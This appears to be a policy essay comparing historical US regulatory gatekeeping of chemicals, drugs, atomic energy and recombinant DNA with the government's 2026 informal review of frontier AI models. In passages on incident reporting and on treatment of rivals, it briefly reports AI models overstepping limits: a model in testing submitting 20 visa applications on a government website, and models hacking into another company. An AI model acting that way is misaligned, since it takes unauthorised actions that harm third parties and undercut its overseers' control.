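Neither system would have caught every danger. Kunnas gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which seemed ideal because they were neither toxic nor flammable. Companies had been making them for about 40 years when two chemists showed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Even a well-staffed gatekeeper in the 1930s would very likely have approved them.

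### Medicines and the disaster of 1937

In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had used safely in tablets. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, which the law did not require it to test. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) gives the death toll as 105. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

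The capacity to assess the medicine existed. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. But no one had the authority to insist on a test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

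To recall the drug, the FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists, who checked thousands of order slips and traced it to individual patients. They and their helpers recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made. The remaining six gallons or so caused all the deaths, so even a recall that retrieves 97% of a product can come too late.

According to the FDA's history, a bill to replace the weak 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. Legislators then added a section on new drugs and passed the bill in June 1938. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly say new regulation follows a tragedy, and that this is an alternative to the theory that industries get the regulation that suits them.

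A tragedy alone was not enough, though. Dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed and blinded people a few years earlier without getting the bill passed. Officials also knew how to use an opportunity. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, was already campaigning for a stronger law, and said after the later deaths that manufacturers were bringing out untried drugs "almost daily". *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of a history by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, says Carpenter documents how the agency's staff worked to exploit such opportunities to expand their influence.

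### Thalidomide and the cost of caution

The 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, much as new chemicals could later go on sale after 90 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States, where the company had only been able to give it to doctors for supposed trials.

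The thalidomide disaster then helped another stalled bill pass, though most of the bill's contents had other origins. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun it largely as an attack on high drug prices. The version Congress enacted in 1962 required companies to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval, however long it took. Thalidomide was an odd reason for these changes, since the FDA had kept it off the American market under existing law and nobody doubted that it worked as a sedative.

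In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the new law cost. He found that companies had introduced a little over 40 new drugs a year before 1962 but only about 16 a year afterwards. Using a model based on the earlier years, he estimated that without the law the number would have stayed at about 40. He weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients saved by not buying useless ones, and concluded that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would have.

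Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries, which suggests that chemists were running out of easy discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to separate the two causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, something specific to the United States, most likely the law, cut research productivity roughly in half. That is a large effect, but well short of Peltzman's estimate that the law explained the whole decline. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a cure.

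The approval queue eventually shrank because drug companies began paying for more reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and the agency hired hundreds of reviewers. In 2002 the General Accounting Office (GAO) reported that the median time to approve an ordinary new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only from about 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after.

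But the fees came with deadlines, which may have rushed some decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Even so, the episode shows that a gatekeeper can speed up a good deal without giving up its power to refuse.

### The atomic monopoly

Congress imposed the strictest control of the four cases on nuclear technology, whose main hazard people understood best. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had shown what an atomic bomb could do, so people did not need a risk assessment to know it.

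Congress argued over who should control atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill would have given military officers a large say. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how scientists became political activists in the dispute, with many who had worked on the bomb campaigning for civilian control. They largely got it. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the army's bomb programme the following January, according to the Nuclear Museum. *Nuclear Power*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains that the government was to own all the special nuclear material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, including any produced later. This went much further than gatekeeping, because private companies had nothing to submit for approval.

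Secrecy explains the monopoly much better than a lag in assessment does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* notes that Congress kept the wartime bomb programme's rigid controls on information. In February 1946, while the Senate was considering the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which helped those who wanted tight security.

A shortage of safeguards did play some part. The act's text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, provides for sharing information about industrial uses "as soon as effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive uses exist. In effect, the act withheld that information until mitigation caught up.

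The end of the government's monopoly on nuclear power helps to separate the two explanations. If the government had kept control because nobody could assess the hazards, it should have given up control once assessors understood them. But Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, a year after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. *Atomic Energy Acts* argues that extreme secrecy was obsolete by then because there was no American monopoly left to protect, and adds that many Republicans had always favoured private ownership.

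Risk assessment was still well behind when the government's monopoly on nuclear power ended. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, but it contained no confident estimate of how likely such an accident was. Insurers would not cover nearly that much, so Congress limited the companies' liability to $560 million.

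Central gatekeeping outlasted the monopoly. Private companies still needed a licence from the commission for every reactor. Secrecy can explain why the state owned everything in 1946, but not why it still licensed reactors long after the secrets were out. Concern about accidents was an obvious reason for the licensing. The commission was also supposed to promote nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress gave the licensing to a separate body.

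### Genetic engineers write their own rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. There was almost no evidence either way, so in one sense risk assessment lagged completely behind the technology, but no accident or illness had occurred.

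Scientists themselves forced the decision in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying recombinant DNA experiments. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, and it helped that few laboratories could do such work. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. These ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

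The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. It could enforce them because a university that broke them might lose its grants. Private companies were free to ignore them, though many complied.

NIH set the rules and at first reviewed many experiments itself. Each institution also had to form a biosafety committee to check its researchers' plans and laboratories, and from 1978 the committees had to include outsiders. By the early 1980s less review was required, and these local committees did most of it, while NIH kept a few categories of experiment for itself. Cities could add their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments in 1976, appointed a panel of ordinary citizens to study the matter, and let the work resume under a local ordinance in 1977. Congress considered several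 bills to create national regulation but passed none.

In this case assessment caught up with the technology. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as experience and experiments gave little sign of danger. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form infected mice far less readily than the virus itself.

This is the best evidence in the four histories that decentralised oversight can deal with a lag, but the experiments may have been fairly safe, in which case almost any system would have worked, as would having no system at all. Most of the people who judged the risk also wanted to do the research, which was an obvious weakness. The 1974 moratorium could be voluntary because most of the researchers knew one another and depended on public grants, whereas competing companies would have found it harder to stop.

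### Lag, disaster or secrecy?

The table lists the main decisions. It splits the history of chemicals in two because the 1976 and 2016 laws gave EPA such different powers.

| Decision | Lag in assessment | What forced it | Who gained power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, 1976 | Very large | Pollution scandals | EPA, which could object to new chemicals | Few restrictions in 40 years |
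| Chemicals, 2016 | Very large | Slow reviews, and industry's wish for one national standard | EPA, which must decide before production | 571 submissions waiting in June 2026 |
| Drugs, 1938 and 1962 | Small for the 1937 elixir | Two disasters | FDA | Fewer new drugs, and long waits until the fees of 1992 |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Small for bombs, large for reactors | War and military secrecy | Atomic Energy Commission | State monopoly until 1954, then licensing |
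| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Almost total | Scientists' own warning | NIH for the rules, local committees for much of the reviewing | Looser rules from 1978 |

Lag is a poor predictor of central control in these cases. Chemicals and recombinant DNA had the largest lags, but at first regulators got only a weak right to object to chemicals, and a network of local committees oversaw recombinant DNA. Drugs got a strong gatekeeper after a disaster that a few animal tests would have prevented. The 2016 chemicals reform fits the claim that lag leads to central control much better, so a long lag may eventually make a gatekeeper more likely, but that case suggests the effect is slow.

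Disasters are a better predictor, particularly of when control arrives. Both drug laws passed within about a year of a disaster, after long delays. But the dinitrophenol disaster led to no law, and other disasters have led to laws of a different kind. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress required American companies to tell local communities which hazardous chemicals they kept. The requirement gave more people information without giving anyone the power to approve a chemical. It seems that disasters make governments act, but that the response depends on which proposals are ready and who has been promoting them.

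Control was tightest where there was military secrecy, but atomic energy is the only such case. It was also unusually easy to monopolise, because in 1946 the government already owned the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. Secrecy might achieve much less with a technology that people can copy.

Four cases cannot settle which of these factors matters most. If each factor is either present or absent, they can combine in eight ways, and four cases can cover at most half of those. The cases are also not independent, since the members of Congress who debated chemicals in the 1970s already had the FDA as an example. All four centre on the United States, whose courts and federal system affected the results.

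The way the cases were chosen is a more serious problem. Each is famous partly because some sort of regulation followed, so they can't show how often a lag leads to no regulation. A fair test would list technologies that outran their assessors, regardless of what happened next, and count how many acquired a gatekeeper. The list would include software, which so far has no gatekeeper.

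## Did a lag in assessment bring central gatekeeping of AI to the United States in 2026?

In the summer of 2026 the US government began to decide, in practice, when American companies could release their most capable AI models. Congress had passed no law to that effect, and the president's executive order disclaimed any mandatory licence. A shortage of trusted assessment helped bring this about, but it explains why the government acted clumsily better than why it wanted control.

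### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

Donald Trump returned to office promising to keep government out of the AI industry's way. On his first day he rescinded an order by President Biden that had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models and report on those with potential military uses. His administration changed course after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans to vet new models before release. Some officials wanted only first access to each model, with no power to block it.

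The White House's cyber office was also working on a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local agencies used them. One source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said this work began before Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department was expanding its testing too. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

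The White House shelved a draft executive order on 21 May. A major sticking point was reportedly how long the government would have a model before anyone else did. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis of the final order, cites press reports that officials cut the period from a planned 90 days to 30, which did much to win over sceptical companies. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

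### How the order works

Apart from its measures on cyber defence, such as the clearinghouse for software flaws, the order creates a procedure for reviewing AI models. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for four steps:

1. Several agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and set the level of skill that makes a model a "covered frontier model".
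2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a particular model reaches that level.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

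Developers take part voluntarily, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the arrangement.

None of the four steps lets the government refuse a release. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that hacked poorly but could help someone design a pathogen would escape review. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long "early" access can last. As Just Security points out, the 30 days come before release to the partners, not to the public. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to chosen partners indefinitely.

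Strictly, the disclaimer means only that this section of the order does not authorise a licence. An agency can still require one under another law, because a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have. A further clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

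### Eighteen days offline

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards, and was meant for general use. Researchers had reported a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

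*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the letter as the end of a 24-hour scramble. The Treasury Secretary had heard about the safeguard problem from another company's chief executive. Six weeks later it was still unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claim. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

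The order's legal basis was doubtful. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive technology, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Nobody had settled whether that rule covers a foreigner who types questions into a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reports that an American legal-technology firm with Canadian developers brought the first lawsuit. It sued on 23 June, and the models were available again a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

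In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic, which had resisted a voluntary request, promised within three weeks to give federal authorities its future frontier models for testing before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a safeguard failure is.

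### GPT-5.6 waits for clearance

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but that day it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had done it at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the request as pressure and the partners as organisations the government had vetted. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which took place the next day.

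Google apparently cooperated more readily. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. These delays are short compared with the year or more that many new chemicals have waited for an EPA decision, but AI models go out of date much faster than chemicals. If a model leads the market for four months, a 13-day delay takes away about a tenth of that time. Stratfor warns that such restrictions could hand a victory to Chinese rivals. A two-week delay seems too short to do that, but unpredictable delays will make it harder for companies to plan.

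### Rules that only some companies have seen

At the beginning of August an official said that the voluntary review framework was finished (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review what Forlini calls the current draft, so the framework may not have been quite finished. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

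The administration still had not published the framework by 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists some things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Publishing the screen would do little harm to security and would help newcomers most, because the large companies have already seen the rules. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely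 absent from the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework.

### British testers and a new task force

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The request probably explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Anthropic declined to comment but had already written that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to the model.

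The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays an 11 October report that American developers could again give the institute early access.

By then the White House had an AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force after the administration's preferred term for AI. On 9 October the task force announced that companies must report security incidents involving their models and fix the causes. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called this duty a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties. The task force did not formally adopt its charter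 until about a week later, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

In November the task force discussed getting operators in critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The law behind much of the existing information-sharing was due to expire the following month. Such reports could give testers some of the accident records they lack. They would add to what the government knows without giving it more say over what companies release.

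### Voluntary in name only?

Critics on the left and the right say that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step amounts to a licence. But by August the government was setting the standards, helping to choose who got early access, and clearing models for general release. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) came to a similar conclusion on 26 June, the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Both rely on the order of events. OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline, so it had good reason to think that refusing would harm it.

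The administration responds that companies choose to take part. The executive order supports this, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Sources at the leading developers told Axios that they wanted to get defensive tools to defenders faster and hoped to avoid more draconian measures. OpenAI plans to go further than the order by pushing for mandatory evaluations, according to Just Security.

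The critics have the stronger argument. A gatekeeper's power can rest on practice alone, and the practice in the summer of 2026 was fairly clear. Anthropic resisted a request and lost its market for 18 days, while OpenAI agreed to one and then waited for clearance. These are only two cases, but they involve two of the leading developers, and other companies will have noticed. The disclaimer in the executive order does not settle the question, because the Commerce Department used a different law.

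The gatekeeping is unusual, however, because three bodies share it. The NSA judges the models' abilities, the White House makes the requests, and the Commerce Department can enforce them. This can still amount to central gatekeeping, but it does not cover all models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can release models without asking the US government, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

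Several bills in Congress would write parts of the system into law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in July, would require security testing and independent audits of frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to congressional leaders. The Center for American Progress describes two others, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at rules for restricting dangerous models. The center wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Rasser would go further and create a review agency by statute.

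### Was assessment too slow?

Rasser's article contains the best case that a shortage of assessment was the cause. The United States had no trusted, standard process for judging claims that a model was dangerous, and no remedy between doing nothing and shutting the model down. On 12 June, the classified benchmark was not due for another seven weeks. Officials had one company's word against another's and chose the only strong tool available. The ending also fits this account, because the government restored access after two weeks of work with Anthropic, much as it would have if it had been waiting for an assessment.

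But officials in June faced a single reported problem with two closely related models, not a queue like those that delay the assessment of software flaws and chemicals. NIST had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, and Britain had a well-funded institute that could have tested them. Officials lacked an assessor whose verdict they would accept and a milder remedy, such as a deadline for a repair. A larger testing staff would not necessarily have supplied either. The June order is therefore fairly good evidence that weak institutions lead to crude control, but much weaker evidence that control comes from hazards arriving faster than anyone can examine them.

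The administration's later conduct also suggests that a shortage of assessors was not its main worry. Trump's order widened the routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists but provided no new money, and the Commerce Department's testing centre stayed tiny. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, had no visible role in the task force. In September the White House asked companies to withhold their models from the British institute, the best-funded assessor, which a government short of assessors would have had little reason to do.

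Officials may have been frightened by the danger itself rather than by a lag in assessing it. People can understand a hazard well and still want central control of it, as Congress did with the atomic bomb in 1946. Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was well documented by May, and Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it. Fear of the danger explains the timing better than a lag does, since testers had been struggling to keep up with AI models for years before the White House took an interest.

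### A habit of controlling access

Just Security's analysis places the executive order in a wider pattern it calls the "Chokepoint State". The term builds on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how powerful states exploit control over crucial points in economic and information networks. A government that controls such a point can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without passing a law. The analysis compares the order to export controls on computer chips and to an offer of privileged access to federal money for universities that accepted new obligations. On this view, the promise of early access to a frontier model works the same way.

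The theory fits the undefined "trusted partners", the decision to design the framework with the leading developers, and the secrecy that followed, none of which a shortage of assessors explains. It may also explain why those developers cooperated. A company that helps write the rules can protect its position and invoke the government's authority when it withholds a model.

The theory has two weaknesses. The administration had the same habits throughout 2025, when it showed little interest in controlling the release of AI models, so something else must have changed in 2026. The theory also fits either decision the government makes, since it treats withholding approval as punishment and granting it as a reward. It would be more convincing if it explained why a government that wanted control gave up 60 of its planned 90 days, lifted its export controls after less than three weeks, and dropped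 its request about British testing. A threat may work without being carried out, but by that reasoning almost any retreat could be counted as evidence of strength.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

By June 2026 the administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. A senior Pentagon official publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser accepts that an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity behind the June order, but his argument does not depend on that suspicion.

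Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called one designation unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Lin's ruling remained in force, and Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.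 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Both rulings concern the Pentagon's designations, not the export-control order, which came from a different department for a different stated reason. The administration was also divided. Around the start of May, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation and use Anthropic's new models.

Officials gave Anthropic an order without details but gave OpenAI a request. A grudge against Anthropic might explain the difference, but so might the companies' responses, since Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request first and OpenAI agreed to its own. The quarrel with Anthropic cannot explain the whole system, because the executive order applied to every developer, OpenAI had to delay its launch without any similar dispute, and the September request covered both companies.

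### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations can be true together, but they predict different things.

| Evidence | Shortage of trusted assessment | Habit of controlling access | Quarrel with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records behind the 12 June letter | Officials looked for a technical judgement and could not get one they trusted | Officials discussed who should have the models and on what terms | Officials discussed how to punish the company |
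| Response to a similar flaw in a rival's model | Much the same | Depends on what the rival offers | Milder |
| Content of the secret framework | Clear criteria, with release once a model meets them | Wide discretion over partners and dates | Little of relevance |
| Once good assessors are in place | Control loosens | Control stays | No change unless the quarrel ends |

Officials' records from June would be the most direct evidence, and the lawsuits or a congressional inquiry might make some of them public. They would need careful reading, because officials who wanted to punish a company would have had good reason to cite national security instead.

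We already have a partial test of how the government treats rivals. Forlini reports that in July OpenAI confirmed its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. These break-ins were more concrete than a reported way around safeguards, yet neither company is publicly known to have lost its market because of them. This suggests that the government was not simply responding to how serious each hazard was. It also suggests that the quarrel mattered less after the settlement of 30 June, although by then both companies were cooperating with government testing, and officials may have seen no need for an order.

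The best long-term evidence of why the government asks companies to wait for clearance will be what it does as assessment improves. It could expand its testing centre, let British and private testers check the results, and publish the standard a model must meet. If it then stopped asking, a shortage of trusted assessment would look like the main cause. If it kept deciding who could have each new model and when, the desire for control would be the better explanation.

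## What goes wrong when one body decides?

A lag in assessment justifies central gatekeeping only if a central body would make better decisions than the alternatives, make them in time, and not abuse its position. There are good reasons to doubt this. The first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States provide the clearest evidence that a gatekeeper can make a shortage worse.

### One authorised test

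A gatekeeper hires its assessors from the same small pool as everybody else. Giving it the power to refuse a product does not increase the number of virologists, so approval rules add no capacity by themselves. They can even reduce it if they stop people from doing work they could already do.

From 4 February until 29 February 2020, the United States had only one authorised test for the new coronavirus, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a report by the health department's inspector general. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the government's public health agency, had developed the test, and the FDA authorised it a day after receiving the complete application. CDC made it available to 115 laboratories, but 26 public health laboratories had found by 12 February that one of its components did not work properly. On 21 February,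 CDC told the FDA that only seven laboratories were using the test.

Local and commercial laboratories could apply for authorisation to use their own COVID-19 tests, but many did not know this, and most could not get the samples they needed to prove that a test worked. *Limitations of COVID-19 testing and case data* describes the rules at the time as prohibiting such tests. In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, a Florida health official recalls hearing that the state would put federal funding at risk if it ran its own test. Florida's officials "sat on [their] hands" from 2 to 28 February, while other countries were already testing.

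On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their own tests and apply afterwards. Within a week, seven laboratories had told the agency that they would do so. The number reached 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

The official test failed partly because CDC had assigned very few people to it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a yearly budget of at most $300,000. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. A second CDC laboratory made both the test's ingredients and the viral material used to check them, which it would normally have avoided because one could contaminate the other. CDC then shipped the kits before finishing quality control.

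In February, FDA reviewers took a day to authorise CDC's test and stood by at weekends to deal with changes to it, so they were not the bottleneck. The damage came from relying on a single test. Suppose, for illustration, that any new test has a 20% chance of failing. A country that authorises only one then has a 20% chance of having no working test, but with three independently made tests the chance falls below 1%. The CVE catalogue of software flaws, which nearly lost its funding in 2025, was also a single point of failure.

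Later that spring, the FDA ran short of reviewers. Its microbiology staff normally handle about 100 applications for such tests a year, but they received more than 100 a month for three months in a row. One reviewer had 28 at once. Developers had submitted 731 tests by the end of May. The FDA had authorised 117 of them by then, and it authorised another 101 over the following year. Most submissions were poor and used up reviewers' time, much as reports of invented software flaws do.

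But the looser rules also let bad tests through. The FDA later analysed 125 applications from laboratories that had developed their own tests and found design or validation problems in 82. It had been even more lenient with antibody tests, which show past infection. By the end of April, manufacturers had put 164 of these on the market without authorisation. By November, the agency had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted tests. Officials have since called the antibody policy "flawed".

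*Invited commentary* disputes that America failed to contain the virus because it ran too few tests, and blames backlogs at private laboratories and tests of uneven quality. That is fair for the rest of the year, when the country was running more tests than any other except China, but it does not excuse what happened in February. The episode supports checking tests, but not making everyone wait for a single one. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a single official benchmark that turned out to be faulty. The classified hacking benchmark in Trump's executive order could become one, and few outsiders would be able to notice.

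### What the office does not know

The FDA learned from news reports, rather than from laboratories, that far fewer laboratories were testing than it had assumed. It dealt directly with test developers but had little contact with the people who used the tests. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought central offices would always miss information like this.

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues against central economic planning. A planner could work out the best use of a country's resources if someone supplied all the facts, but nobody has them all. Many of the most useful facts concern "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, knows which boats are about to sail half empty. These facts change daily, and statistics compiled for a central office leave most of them out. Hayek concluded that the people who have such knowledge should make the decisions,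 and that they can learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without hearing about the mine.

Much of the risk from AI is local in this way. A nurse may know that the night staff accept an AI system's suggested doses without checking them. Regulators in Washington could not learn this by testing the model, and the nurse might not think to report it.

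But prices are a poor guide to catastrophes. A developer whose model helped someone start a pandemic would pay for very few of the deaths, so the model's price would not reflect them. Hayek accepted that some harms call for rules, and wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a ban on certain poisonous substances was compatible with a competitive economy. Some knowledge also isn't local. Whether a model can write a working cyberattack does not depend on where it runs, and a well-equipped laboratory is more likely than a nurse to find out.

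A central office can also ask others for information it lacks. After the association of public health laboratories wrote to the FDA on 24 February, the agency began joining the association's regular calls with CDC, and it changed its policy within five days, though the conversation started only after a test had failed. Hayek's argument therefore does little to weaken the case for central testing of what a model can do, but it is a good reason to leave judgements about particular uses to the people who see those uses.

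### Capture and favouritism

A few companies gain or lose a great deal from each decision a gatekeeper makes, so they hire lobbyists, lend experts and attend meetings. The public has more at stake in total, but each person's share is too small to make lobbying worth the effort. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An established company may even welcome an expensive rule that it can afford and a newcomer can't.

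The American framework for reviewing AI models gives large developers an opportunity of this kind. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that officials presented it to only a handful of companies. It apparently covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. A start-up has to guess at conditions that a company at the briefing can ask officials to explain. The Federation of American Scientists adds that nobody can check whether a company deserves to be a "trusted partner" without criteria for the term.

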